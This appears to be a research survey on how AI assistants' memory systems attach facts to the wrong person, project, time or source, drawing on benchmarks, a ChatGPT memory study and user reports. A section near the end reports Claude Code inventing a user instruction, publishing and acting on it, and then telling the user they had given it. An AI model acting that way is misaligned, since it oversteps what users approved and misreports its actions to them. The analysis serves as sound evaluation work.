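The 12.1 percent wrong-person exposure comes from 145 blocks, all among the 223 requests that used an ambiguous first name, where the rate was 65 percent. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often names overlap, and a user who knows only one Alex would rarely encounter this error. In 94 of the 145 blocks, the correct fact came first and the other person's value appeared lower down, so checking only the top result would have missed most of the exposure.

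The simplest remedy is a participant filter, which keeps only facts about the person the user is writing to. In the main test it removed all wrong-person exposure. But people often write to one person about another. If the user asks about Alex Chen's standup while writing to Priya, the filter discards the answer because it isn't about Priya. When Deng and Sinchaisri tested 200 such requests, the filter kept the current value in only 2.0 percent.

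Their alternative gives each person who matches the name a score:

score = recipient + association + 0.25 × 2^(−days/30)

"Recipient" is 1 if the user is writing to that person and 0 otherwise. "Association" is the share of the recipient's recorded links to other people and things that lead to the candidate. The last term starts at 0.25 and halves for every 30 days since the store last received a fact about the candidate. The system then converts the scores into probabilities:

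probability of a candidate = e^(score/0.5) / sum of e^(score/0.5) over all candidates

Suppose the user is writing to Alex Chen, both Alexes came up today, and the store has no recorded links. Alex Chen scores 1 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the other Alex scores 0.25. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2.5 and 0.5, so the probability for Alex Chen is e^2.5 / (e^2.5 + e^0.5) = 12.18 / 13.83, or about 0.88. The system keeps facts about the more probable Alex and facts that concern neither Alex.

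If the user is writing to Priya instead, neither Alex gets the point for being the recipient. Suppose 60 percent of Priya's links lead to Alex Chen and 20 percent to the other Alex. Their scores are then 0.85 and 0.45, and the probability for Alex Chen is about 0.69, though this is a rescaled score rather than a measured chance of being right. The system will choose Alex Chen, which is wrong whenever the user means the other Alex.

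| Rule | Blocks with another person's value | Clean blocks | Current value found when the request concerns a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 87.7% | 98.5% |
| Participant filter | 0% | 99.8% | 2.0% |
| Identity score | 3.2% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Drop facts that match much less well than the best one | 0.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% |

The last rule looks best in the table, but it depends on the two people's facts being worded differently. In a harder set, each pair of people with the same first name had the same kind of meeting, described in the same words and arriving at about the same time. On this set, the last rule let another person's value into 9.2 percent of blocks, while the participant filter and the identity score let in none.

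A small language model that chose between the candidates at the time of the request kept out the wrong person about as well as the score did. But it sometimes took almost two seconds, and it produced fewer clean blocks (93.1 percent, against 96.9 percent for the score on the same requests).

Deng and Sinchaisri caution that these rules only rank facts and don't control access to them. Even an exposure of 3.2 percent could be too high if a fact about one Alex must never appear in a message to the other.

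### Two people stored under one name

The identity score works only if the store already has separate entries for the two people. If it lists both as "alex", there is only one candidate, so the formula gives it a probability of 1 whatever the score. The system then keeps both people's facts.

Deng and Sinchaisri found this problem when they put all ten conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark into one store. Three of the conversations had a speaker called John, and the store recorded all three speakers as "john". For questions from those conversations, 54.3 percent of memory blocks contained a fact from another John's conversation. The identity score made no difference. The figure was 54.8 percent with a version that relied on whom each John was discussed with, but the participant filter lowered it to 30.1 percent.

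The 54.3 percent is not comparable with the 12.1 percent from the controlled test. In LoCoMo, any fact from another John's conversation counted as an error, even if it had nothing to do with the question. The conversations also involve unrelated people, whereas an assistant's store usually belongs to one user. But a user can easily know two Johns, and once the store has combined them, only the original messages or some other detail can separate them.

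The opposite problem is one person or project with two names. The system in the controlled test treats two names as the same if one contains every word of the other, so "halcyon" and "the halcyon" count as one project. But the rule would also merge two different people if the user always called one "Alex Chen" and the other just "Alex".

### When nothing stored fits the request

The harder set also included 60 requests for a meeting room that nobody had mentioned. The right response was an empty block, but with every search method and identity rule, every block contained a meeting time or similar value. The scoring counted all meeting values as wrong here, apparently including the intended person's own, so some of these blocks may have contained other details about the right person's meeting.

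Deng and Sinchaisri tested two rules for leaving the block empty:

- The slot gate works out what kind of detail the user wants, and returns nothing unless a retrieved fact gives that detail for a sufficiently probable person. It left the block empty for all 60 requests and for only 0.2 percent of answerable requests in the main test. But it relies on a list of the six kinds of detail in the test.
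- The margin gate needs no such list. It returns nothing unless the best fact clearly stands out from the others and shares enough words with the request. It caught none of the 60 requests and wrongly withheld facts for 15.8 percent of answerable ones. On LoCoMo it caught 95.0 percent of unanswerable questions but also blocked 73.9 percent of answerable ones.

The models' answers depended heavily on whether the block contained the correct value. Deng and Sinchaisri gave 240 ordinary requests to two small language models. Another person's value appeared in 12.5 percent of the blocks, but only 1.3 percent of one model's answers and 1.7 percent of the other's gave that value. When the correct value was also in the block, the models nearly always chose it.

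They then used 36 requests from the harder set, 24 with an answer in the store and 12 without. All 36 blocks contained a wrong value, which one model repeated in 12 answers and the other in 11. The identity score removed the other person's value from the 24 answerable blocks, but the number of wrong answers stayed the same because the models had made their errors on the unanswerable requests. Adding the slot gate reduced wrong answers to zero.

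In this test, the models mostly gave wrong values when the block contained nothing better. The prompt probably contributed, since it required the models to continue the user's sentence with only the next words, which left little room for "I don't know". A chat assistant that can decline to answer might do better.

Old values followed a similar pattern. Without keys, 154 of the 240 blocks contained an old value, usually next to the current one. One model repeated the old value in 45 answers and the other in 67. When messages arrived out of order, an old value appeared in 13.3 percent of blocks, often without the current one, and the larger model repeated it at the same rate.

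### How often memory systems miss a change

The controlled test used simple messages and a system that Deng and Sinchaisri built for it. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested six available memory systems on long conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users. They had a list of the facts each system should save and the changes it should make, so they could score the write step separately from the answers.

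In conversations averaging about 160,000 tokens per user, the systems made 5.2 to 62.1 percent of the required updates correctly, missed 37.5 to 94.3 percent, and made at most 1.2 percent wrongly. The low share of wrong updates is less reassuring than it looks because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the systems often failed to save the original fact and so had nothing to update. Such a miss is an omission and leaves no outdated value in memory.

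The scoring may also overstate the misses. To check an update, Chen and colleagues retrieved the ten most relevant records and had GPT-4o judge them, so a correct record outside the top ten would have counted as missing. Deng and colleagues, who developed the *MemTrace* method for tracing memory errors, similarly argue that the results of such a search may not reflect how the system behaves.

HaluMem reports that between 15 and 30 percent of the systems' final answers were wrong, but it doesn't report misattribution separately. The figure includes answers that used other people's details, old values or invented facts.

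### Dates that move when a record changes

To find out what goes wrong inside the write step, Deng and colleagues recorded every operation in four memory systems and had people trace 160 failures back to their causes. They define an update error as one in which a record first held the necessary information and a later change removed or damaged it. Mem0, the only one of the four that rewrites individual records, produced several examples in simulated conversations:

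- In August, a user mentioned artwork made "last week". A later update left the wording alone but gave the record an October date, so "last week" now pointed to the wrong month.
- A man called Dave went to two car shows. When he mentioned the second, Mem0 changed "last weekend" in the record of the first to "last Friday", and the two visits became one.
- A record said that a user had bought a tennis racket at a sports store downtown. An update about the user's game kept the racket but dropped the store.

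The first two are misattributions by time, and the third is an omission. The artwork error would be particularly hard for a user to spot because the text of the memory still matches what the user said.

These cases come from a report that GPT-5.4 wrote using the tracing tool's diagnoses. When Deng and colleagues compared the tool with human judgments on Mem0 failures, it identified the right type of error in 70 percent of cases and the right faulty step in 59 percent. The report gives no rates, so the examples suggest possible mechanisms but don't show how common each one is.

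In *GRAVITY*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) also found wrong dates, but in a different kind of system. They used a language model to turn conversations into profiles of people, dated records of events and summaries of topics, then added this material to the prompts of five existing memory systems. Average accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 59.3 to 66.8 percent, but some previously correct answers became wrong.

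In one case, the assistant was asked when James met Samantha. The correct answer was August 9, 2022. Without the added records, the assistant said "August 2022", which the grader accepted. With them, it said September 3. The system had turned someone's vague description of the date into an exact date that was wrong. This is a misattribution if September 3 came from another event, but if the software miscalculated it from a phrase such as "recently", it invented a date for a real meeting.

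### Facts that move between profiles

Sun and colleagues examined 50 of the answers that had become wrong and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share of the 50 answers |
|---|---|
| A specific fact disappeared into a broader description | 38% |
| The system assigned the wrong date to a vague time | 32% |
| One person's or thing's details entered another's profile | 20% |
| A broad topic replaced a distinctive event | 10% |

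In an example of the third cause, an assistant was asked which language a man called Tim knows besides German. It correctly answered "Spanish", but changed its answer to "French" after receiving his profile. That detail came from another person or thing in the same conversation. Sun and colleagues attribute such leaks to matching names and ambiguous references such as "he".

The 20 percent is a share of newly wrong answers, not of all answers. Across the five systems, 562 of 7,700 answers went from right to wrong. If the sample is representative, leaks between profiles turned about 1.5 percent of all answers from right to wrong. The sample contains only ten such cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4 percent. The estimate also leaves out leaks on questions the assistant was already getting wrong.

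On the same questions, 1,130 answers went from wrong to right, and some of these involved repaired bindings. One memory system had merged Maria's two dog adoptions into one record and answered that she had adopted one dog. Her profile listed both adoptions, and the assistant answered correctly when it used the profile.

All five systems used the same profiles, so they could also share the same mistakes. With the profiles added, all five got the same 168 questions wrong. For 65 of those, at least one system had been right without the profiles.

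The model could have avoided some of these errors, because it had the original memories and was instructed to treat them as the main evidence and the profiles as background. But a short, definite profile entry could outweigh a longer and more accurate passage. Including the original memories still helped in a test with one memory system, where accuracy was 85.5 percent with both the original memories and the new records, and 80.3 percent with the new records alone.

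Even when its stored profiles are correct, an assistant can attach an attribute to the wrong person after retrieval. In the machine-written report on another system, EverMemOS, Deng and colleagues include cases in which the prompt held the right facts but the answering model attached a description to the wrong person or thing.

### When the assistant's words become the user's facts

A store can lose the source of a statement as well as its owner. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the simulated assistant mention false things that the user never confirmed. In one example, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user then talks about Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves Mark.

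The system treated the assistant's mistaken remark as information from the user. Mark's name appears in the conversation, so the record is not a fabrication in the sense used here. The table compares how often five systems saved such remarks with how often they saved the facts they were supposed to keep. The longer conversations added irrelevant material, up to a million tokens per user.

| System | False remarks saved | Real facts saved | False remarks saved, longer conversations | Real facts saved, longer conversations |
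|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 43% | 12% | 3% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 44% | 43% | 12% | 2% |
| Memobase | 19% | 15% | 15% | 6% |
| MemOS | 55% | 74% | 71% | 82% |
| Supermemory | 48% | 42% | 63% | 53% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, Memobase ignored the largest share of false remarks in the shorter conversations, but it also ignored 85 percent of the real facts. Only MemOS saved real facts clearly more often than false remarks, and it still saved more than half of the false ones. The other systems seem to have differed in how readily they saved anything, but not in how well they told the two apart. The rates for real facts and false remarks are based on different statements, and GPT-4o graded them, so small differences between the two rates mean little.

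A memory system that ignores everything the assistant says can lose information the user asks about later. According to the machine-written report by Deng and colleagues, Mem0's instructions limit it to saving facts from the user's messages. When an assistant gave a user a list of music venues in Portland, Mem0 saved none of it and could not answer a later question about the list. Recording the assistant as the source would let a system keep the list without treating it as something the user said.

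Despite those instructions, Mem0 saved 43 percent of the false remarks in HaluMem, although the two studies may have used different versions of the software. A system also needs to preserve how certain a statement was. The report on EverMemOS describes a user who intended to book campsites, which the system treated as enough evidence that the sites were already booked.

Storing a memory's source doesn't help the model if the source is left out of the prompt. Sun and colleagues' system records which messages each profile entry came from, but it puts only the finished entry in the prompt, which doesn't show whether Tim, a friend or the assistant supplied the detail. Researchers could still use the stored reference to find the mistake afterward.

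### Facts from the wrong project

Evidence about projects is much thinner than evidence about people. The closest large test is *PersistBench*, but its 53 percent failure rate for cross-domain leakage isn't even a rough estimate of wrong-project errors, because an answer could fail without containing a false statement. If an assistant mentions Harbor's May 18 deadline in an unrelated conversation about Orchard, the fact is irrelevant but true. The assistant misattributes the deadline only if it says that Orchard is due on May 18.

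A new test could use the same kind of questions but give every project its own deadline, then count how often the assistant gives one project's deadline as another's.

Deng and Sinchaisri included project deadlines and budgets in their controlled test, but their measure of wrong-owner exposure covered only people with the same first name. It would not have counted Harbor's May 18 date appearing in a block about Orchard. The studies of the write step don't report separate rates for projects either, so it is still unknown how often assistants confuse one project with another.

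## Tests of assistants shared by several people

Some assistants serve a whole team or family in a group chat and can store what anyone writes in the same memory. A shared assistant has to track who is asking, as well as who made each statement and whom it concerns. Suppose Priya writes in the Harbor team's chat that Alex Chen's standup has moved to 10:45. Priya is the source and Alex Chen is the owner. If Alex Chen then asks the assistant "When is my standup?", the right answer is 10:45. If the other Alex asks the same question, the right answer is 11:15. If Tom asks and nobody has mentioned a standup for him, the assistant should say that it doesn't know.

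A word's meaning can also depend on who is asking. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "token", which means a unit of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design systems. Conflicting statements are also harder to handle when they come from different people. If Priya wants Harbor's weekly report kept short and Tom wants it detailed, both preferences are current, and the later message should not replace the earlier one.

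### Questions that depend on the asker

Yang and colleagues generated 120,000 workplace chat messages, divided equally among technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Each field had 6 to 18 participants, each with a role, a tone and a level of expertise. A program chose each message's author, thread and project stage, and GPT-5 then wrote the text. About 5 percent of the messages contained a deliberate mistake, such as an outdated detail, and participants reversed an earlier decision 352 times.

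To create a question, a language model usually started from a message that contained the answer and assigned the question to a particular asker. An agent that could search the chat then tried to answer it. If the agent succeeded, the model made the question harder and the agent tried again. Yang and colleagues kept only the questions that the agent got wrong. There are six types:

- Multi-hop questions require facts from several distant messages.
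- Knowledge-update questions concern a decision that changed.
- Term-ambiguity questions use the asker's vocabulary, while the message with the answer uses another role's term for the same thing.
- User-implicit questions say "I" or "my", so the system has to know who is asking.
- Temporal questions involve dates and phrases such as "by Friday".
- Abstention questions ask for something that nobody mentioned.

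The table compares two of the five agent memory systems in the test with keyword search, which ranks the original messages by the words they share with the question. GPT-5 wrote all the answers. The numbers of questions are calculated from the published percentages.

| Question type | Questions | Keyword search | Hindsight | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 182 | 40.1% | 42.3% | 22.0% |
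| Knowledge update | 107 | 25.2% | 17.8% | 4.7% |
| Term ambiguity | 106 | 14.2% | 37.7% | 11.3% |
| User-implicit | 49 | 40.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Temporal | 162 | 54.9% | 54.9% | 16.7% |
| Abstention | 109 | 78.0% | 77.1% | 82.6% |
| All | 715 | 43.2% | 46.0% | 25.7% |

Hindsight had the best overall score, but it answered only 20 more questions correctly than keyword search. The other three memory systems, HippoRAG, A-Mem and MemGPT, scored 39.7, 35.1 and 28.2 percent, so keyword search beat four of the five. Keyword search also costs almost nothing to set up, whereas building Hindsight's memory cost an average of $32 per field.

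Almost half of Mem0's correct answers were abstentions. It correctly answered only 15.5 percent of the 606 questions that had an answer in the chat. Yang and colleagues attribute its high abstention score to how little it stores, not to any skill at recognizing missing information.

These scores don't measure how often the systems fail on ordinary questions, because the test includes only questions that a search agent had already failed. That selection probably lowered the search methods' scores most, which makes the keyword result more striking. The memory systems used GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to extract and summarize information, so newer models might lose less at the write step.

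Low accuracy also doesn't show how often an assistant misattributes information, since a wrong answer can be an omission, an outdated value or a fabrication. Zheng and colleagues, who used the same test for SpeakerMem-R1, include the user-implicit questions among those that check whether source and owner stay consistent. But the test has only 49 user-implicit questions, and 43 of those come from technology and finance.

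### Where the answers go wrong

Yang and colleagues also divided the errors by stage. They counted an error as a retrieval failure if no message supporting the correct answer reached the model, and as a reasoning failure if at least one did but the model still answered incorrectly. This analysis leaves out the abstention questions and appears to cover only technology and finance. Depending on the system, retrieval failures accounted for 41 to 79 percent of all questions and reasoning failures for 7 to 24 percent.

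GPT-5 therefore usually answered correctly when it had the right message. The exception was term ambiguity, where nearly every system's accuracy stayed below 40 percent even when retrieval succeeded. Separating retrieval from answering doesn't isolate misattribution, which can arise at either stage.

Yang and colleagues trace the failures to two features of memory systems designed for one user. First, the user ID determines which store the software opens but doesn't affect what the system extracts or retrieves. Second, when two statements conflict, the newer one overwrites the older, so Tom's preference for a detailed report would erase Priya's preference for a short one.

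The results support this account only in part. Yang and colleagues attribute Mem0's score of 4.7 percent on knowledge updates to its keeping obsolete statements alongside new ones, which is the opposite of overwriting. The update questions also concern group decisions that changed, so they don't test whether a system keeps both preferences when two people disagree. And the systems differ in many ways besides their use of identity, so it is hard to attribute a difference in scores to any one design choice.

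*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) made a more controlled comparison and measured attribution directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote conversations for 43 invented groups of 4 to 30 friends, relatives or acquaintances. The test included 80 multiple-choice questions about who had expressed a particular view when another member had said something similar. GPT-4o mini always chose the answers, but the material it received varied.

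| Material the model received | Correct speaker |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 75% |
| Original messages found by search | 82% |
| Extracted facts, labeled with the person they describe | 78% |
| Records from Graphiti | 46% |
| Records from LangMem | 39% |
| Records from Mem0 | 31% |
| Records from Cognee | 25% |

The four memory systems got 54 to 75 percent of these questions wrong. Those figures are upper limits on misattribution, because a reply of "not enough information" also scores zero.

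The labeled facts came from a system that Owolabi built for the comparison. It searches the same way as the system that stores original messages, but first has a model extract each fact and record its owner, the person it is about. Owolabi credits the owner label for the system's high score. However, the system also stored the speaker's name with every fact, and the questions were about who had spoken. The comparison is good evidence that keeping names helps, but it can't show whether the speaker's name or the owner label raised the score.

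*Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of workplace chats. Its abstract gives a misleading figure of 26 percent accuracy on multi-hop questions, even when a model receives exactly the evidence it needs. In the results, Gemini 3 Flash scores 26.5 percent with the full history and 88.4 percent with the evidence alone. Hu and colleagues attribute the low score to confusion over who said what, but the main results don't count how many answers confused one person with another, and much of the difficulty may be finding a few messages among roughly a million tokens.

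### When only the voice identifies the speaker

An assistant that several people talk to aloud may have only their voices to tell them apart, whereas a group chat shows a name beside every message. *VoxMem* (Sethu, Holden and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that accept audio. Each model received a series of past conversations, with the users' side as audio, followed by a spoken question. The whole history was in the prompt, so no information could be lost in a memory store.

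Of the test's 799 questions, 147 depend on recognizing a speaker. In one example, a user asks what they said earlier about replacing a lamp. The answer is "paused", which that user said in one conversation. In another conversation, a different user said something else about replacing a lamp. Sethu and colleagues include such competing sessions so that a model can't find the answer by topic alone.

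They checked this design in two ways. A program that read only the text of the sessions could barely tell the competing sessions from those with the answer (51 to 56 percent accuracy). When Gemini 3.7 Flash received transcripts instead of audio, its accuracy on answerable speaker questions fell from 69.8 to 10.3 percent.

Sethu and colleagues asked every question with conversation histories of several lengths, from 8,000 tokens (about two and a half minutes of users' speech) to 64,000 (about 20 minutes). At 32,000 tokens, the best model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, answered 38.5 percent of all questions correctly. The five proprietary models averaged 55.6 percent on questions about what someone had said and 32.7 percent on questions about who had said it.

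For the ten models that could handle the longest histories, average accuracy on speaker questions fell from 34.8 percent at the shortest length to 23.1 percent at the longest, although the questions and the evidence stayed the same. The longer histories contained more competing sessions as well as more unrelated talk, so length alone may not explain the decline.

### How many of the errors were misattributions

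Sethu and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash trace the wrong answers at the longest length to their origin. They left out refusals, empty replies and answers that stopped mid-sentence. The audit covered questions about speakers, vocal delivery (such as hesitation) and background sounds. In one class, binding errors, the tested model attached real content from the conversations to the wrong speaker, session or fact. In another, it gave specific answers that nothing in the history supports, which is close to fabrication.

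| | Speaker | Vocal delivery | Background sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the audit | 557 | 1,023 | 633 | 2,213 |
| Binding errors | 244 (44%) | 178 (17%) | 73 (12%) | 495 (22%) |
| Unsupported answers | 45 (8%) | 49 (5%) | 233 (37%) | 327 (15%) |

Sethu and colleagues report a 48 percent share of binding errors on speaker questions because they average the models' separate rates, while the 44 percent here pools all the answers. By either method, models that answered a speaker question wrongly were about five times as likely to misplace real content as to give an unsupported answer. For background sounds, unsupported answers were more common than misplaced content.

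The ten models made 1,260 attempts at answerable speaker questions, and 244 of these (about 19 percent) were binding errors. That is the closest figure in these tests to a misattribution rate, but the audit's category of binding errors doesn't quite match the definition of misattribution because it includes answers taken from the right person but the wrong session.

The audit's binding-error category also leaves out some cases that look like misattribution. For example, Audio-Flamingo-Next had to count the chats that fitted a particular speaker. It answered ten, the number of sessions on the topic, but only two fitted. The answer in effect credits one person with other people's conversations, but the audit classifies it as a failure to find the evidence. The audit counts content from an irrelevant session as a binding error only for certain types of question. This partly explains why 387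 of the 495 binding errors come from a single type, which requires the model to use a voice or sound to find a fact.

Only four of the 2,213 errors were real values from the wrong point in time. The audit left out questions about spoken facts, such as plans that changed, so this count doesn't show that stale values are rare. A second language model agreed with 98 percent of the right-or-wrong scores at the shortest length, but it didn't check the audit's classes.

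The models were also poor at recognizing when they couldn't know the answer. For 21 speaker questions, Sethu and colleagues removed or obscured the necessary evidence, for instance by keeping facts about several users but removing the voice evidence that linked the asker to one of them. At 32,000 tokens, the 15 models correctly declined to answer only 16 percent of the time. The figure is imprecise because there were so few questions, but the models clearly failed to abstain correctly in most cases.

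All the voices in this test came from one speech synthesizer, and each user kept the same voice throughout. Telling speakers apart could be harder in a household with background noise, colds and siblings who sound alike.

### One user's information in another's answer

The most detailed example of accidental mixing between users is a single question that Yang and colleagues followed through eight systems. A compliance officer asks whom they need to have agree on formatting rules for a project. The officer had earlier written that Finance and Data Engineering had to agree. Keyword search, a search by meaning and Hindsight all led to the right answer. The other five systems failed in different ways:

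- Mem0 had reduced several messages to little more than the name of the project phase. The model answered "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams", apparently a guess.
- A-Mem retrieved three posts by a data analyst on the same subject, and the model gave no answer.
- HippoRAG retrieved similar requests from two of the officer's colleagues. The model combined them and added quality assurance and the template owners to the two correct teams.
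- MemGPT also retrieved other people's posts, and the model listed seven groups.
- GraphRAG supplied a summary of many people's messages, and the model again named too many teams.

All five answers score zero, but the errors differ. Yang and colleagues attribute the last three to mixing several speakers' lists. Those three are misattributions because they present other people's requirements as the officer's own. The Mem0 answer looks like a fabrication, and the empty A-Mem answer is an omission. One example chosen for illustration can't show how common each error is.

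A developer can also cause mixing by connecting the software incorrectly. While preparing Mem0 for the test of social groups, Owolabi found that submitting messages one at a time produced records such as "User likes X", which did not identify the speaker. In a group of 30, such a record could describe any member. Owolabi fixed the problem before the evaluation by submitting whole sessions, but a developer who never inspected the stored records could easily miss it.

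In the compliance officer's case, the mixing produced a wrong answer but exposed no secrets, because the messages came from a shared channel. The consequences could be worse if an assistant also talked privately with each member and kept everything in one store, because it could reveal one member's private messages to another. Separate stores would prevent this as long as the software always opened the right one. They would also prevent the assistant from using what Priya said about Alex Chen's standup when Alex asks about it.

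None of these tests measures how often one user's private information reaches another. A tester could adapt the locker test by having all but one user privately give the assistant a unique locker number, then having every user ask "What is my locker number?" If everyone gets the same answer, the system is ignoring who is asking.

A second question would test disclosure separately. If Priya asks for Tom's locker number and the assistant gives it correctly, it has made no misattribution error, but it has revealed something Tom said in private.

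## What is known from assistants in use

The tests of memory stores and shared assistants mostly used invented people, so the researchers knew in advance which fact belonged to whom. Researchers don't have this information for real conversations. The evidence from products in use consists of one study of stored memories, a few reports from users, and some statements by the companies that make the assistants.

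### What ChatGPT saved about its users

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real people. They recruited 80 users, most in Europe or the United States, who each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law, then donated them.

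These histories show each time ChatGPT used its memory tool. The researchers searched for successful saves and matched each one with the text ChatGPT stored and the user message just before it. The entries came from 1,058 conversations by 65 of the 80 donors.

According to the study, ChatGPT created 96 percent of the memories without a request from the user. A program searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save" and found them in 84 cases. It may have missed requests worded differently, such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", so the true share of unrequested memories could be somewhat lower. Users still seem to have requested very few of these memories, and people have little reason to check an entry they never requested.

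Dash and colleagues also describe 84 percent of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. They calculated the share of each memory's words that appeared in the user's history, and 84 percent is the average of those shares. It therefore does not mean that the other 16 percent of memories are wrong. Many of the unmatched words may be harmless paraphrases.

The average was 47 percent when the comparison used just the message that triggered the memory, and 63 percent when it added the user's earlier messages in that conversation. The 84 percent comparison also included memories ChatGPT had already saved, so an entry that repeats an old mistake can score well.

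Word matching can't detect when a memory assigns a fact to the wrong person. Suppose a user writes that Alex Chen's standup is at 10:45 and the other Alex's is at 11:15. A memory that reads "Alex Chen's standup is at 11:15" would score 100 percent, because every word in it appears in the user's message.

### Entries with little support

A second measure comes closer to the question. GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's messages and earlier memories.

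| Rating | Share of entries | Example of a request and the resulting memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | Help with questions for a job interview: the user is preparing for the interview |
| Inferred | 14% | Cheap meals for more energy: the user wants to improve his energy levels through diet |
| Weakly supported | 5% | Bands like Nirvana: the user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | A cover letter, with a file attached: the user's name |

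About 80 entries received the lowest rating, but some of them are probably correct. In the cover letter example, the name presumably came from the attached file, which GPT-4o did not have access to.

Two of the researchers checked 50 entries, ten from each point on the five-point scale, and agreed with GPT-4o about 94 percent of the time. They identified two causes of low ratings: missing files, and memories that went slightly beyond what the user had said. Neither is misattribution, but the check was too small to rule it out. If one in 20 of the entries with the two lowest ratings were misattributed, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time.

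Misattributed entries could also have high ratings, because the scale has no category for a fact about the wrong person. If a user pasted in a friend's message that began "I've just started a new job", GPT-4o might well have rated "User has started a new job" as directly stated. The Nirvana memory could also be misattributed, since the user may have wanted music for someone else's party. The 4 percent figure is therefore not a misattribution rate or an upper limit on one.

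Another entry lost its context when it was saved. A user asked ChatGPT to make someone's occupation more interesting, and ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The person was probably a fictional character, and ChatGPT probably chose the job, but the entry includes neither detail. A model that read it months later could assume the person was someone the user knew.

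The study covers ChatGPT's older saved memories feature, which OpenAI began to replace in June 2026. It also examines only how memories are written, so it can't show how often a bad entry led to a wrong answer.

### When Claude Code credits the user with its own words

*The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two errors by Anthropic's coding agent. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude to list the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked what had happened, Claude said Dwyer had given the instruction. In the second, Claude asked whether to continue an incomplete search for flights, then answered as if it were the user, saying the results were enough.

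*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), a follow-up in April, adds cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an instruction to shut down computing hardware, and then claimed the user had given it. In another, Claude asked whether to commit its changes to a codebase and treated its own words as the user's approval.

These are errors about the source of a statement. They arose within a single conversation, so a memory store can't have caused them, although it could preserve them.

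Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that surrounds the model and assembles its prompts. If the harness labels Claude's own text as the user's, the model is reading its prompt correctly but the label is wrong, which would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had given the order. But a wrong label doesn't explain why Claude wrote something that sounds like a user.

The other explanation is that the model wrote the user's next message itself and later treated it as real. This is plausible because, in laboratory tests, several open models often attributed their own words to the user after a delay. Both explanations can be true if the model writes a message in the user's voice and the harness then mislabels it.

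In an update, Dwyer acknowledges doubts about the harness explanation. People had reported similar errors with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was close to the maximum length. These reports make a fault specific to Claude Code less likely, although other products could have labeling faults of their own. To settle a particular case, an investigator would need the exact prompt the model received, with its labels, because a screenshot shows only how the application displayed the messages.

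Labeling options have changed since then. Claude Opus 4.8, which came out on May 28, 2026, was the first model to accept messages labeled "system" in the middle of a conversation, according to LiteLLM, a company whose software passes requests to AI models. Before that, developers had to use some other label for notices they inserted partway through. That could have blurred the line between the user's messages and the software's, but nothing connects it to Dwyer's cases.

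Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Dwyer publicly. In April 2026 it published a postmortem about a wider decline in Claude Code's quality, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that it covered the causes in full and that the fixes had shipped. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, summarizes the postmortem as attributing the decline to three faults in the harness and none in the models. One fault repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier thinking in sessions left idle for over an hour, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". That fault dates from March 26, two months after Dwyer's first cases, so it can't have caused them.

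### One project mistaken for another

In *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan describes a case involving memory across conversations. When he asked GPT-5.2 about a book draft, it kept commenting on a different book. He took this for an unusually large hallucination until he remembered a conversation about the other book a month earlier, which showed that the material was real but belonged to another project.

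Carrigan suggests that the word "book" led the system to the old conversation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar explanations, but they had read Carrigan's account first, so their agreement adds little evidence. There is also no sign that either model could inspect what the system had retrieved.

Carrigan also found false saved memories, including that he had a son and was taking a supplement for ADHD. These could be facts about someone else, bad inferences or inventions, and only the original conversations could show which. In another entry, "someone they know" enjoys a pumpkin spice latte. This entry doesn't attribute the preference to Carrigan, but it no longer identifies the person who has it.

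Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes running a mock investment exercise with an assistant after making clear that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, while Grush was planning real investments, the assistant mentioned one of the stocks from the exercise and reported how much it had gained. The assistant had treated a pretend purchase as part of Grush's actual finances.

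In the other example, Gemini brought the name of a fictional country from an old writing project into a new one. This is misattribution if Gemini treated the country as part of the new story, but only an irrelevant reminder if it did not. Grush's description doesn't make clear which happened. Tom's Guide's *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week* describes a clearer case of irrelevance, in which Gemini kept bringing up a science fiction book during unrelated tasks.

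### What the makers acknowledge

Google published an unusually specific list of memory errors when it launched Personal Intelligence, the Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and other data. The first example below comes from Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), and the rest come from Venkatachary.

| Google's example | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Gemini infers a love of golf from photos, but the user was at the course for a son | Wrong person |
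| It treats an upcoming application deadline as past | Wrong time |
| It takes a mother for a grandmother | Wrong relationship, which could attach other facts to the wrong person |
| It suggests an anniversary dinner with a former partner | Outdated, or stale if the user's data show the separation |
| It recommends the sequel to a book that the user returned | True purchase, but a later event is missing |
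| It suggests a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak | Overlooked correction |

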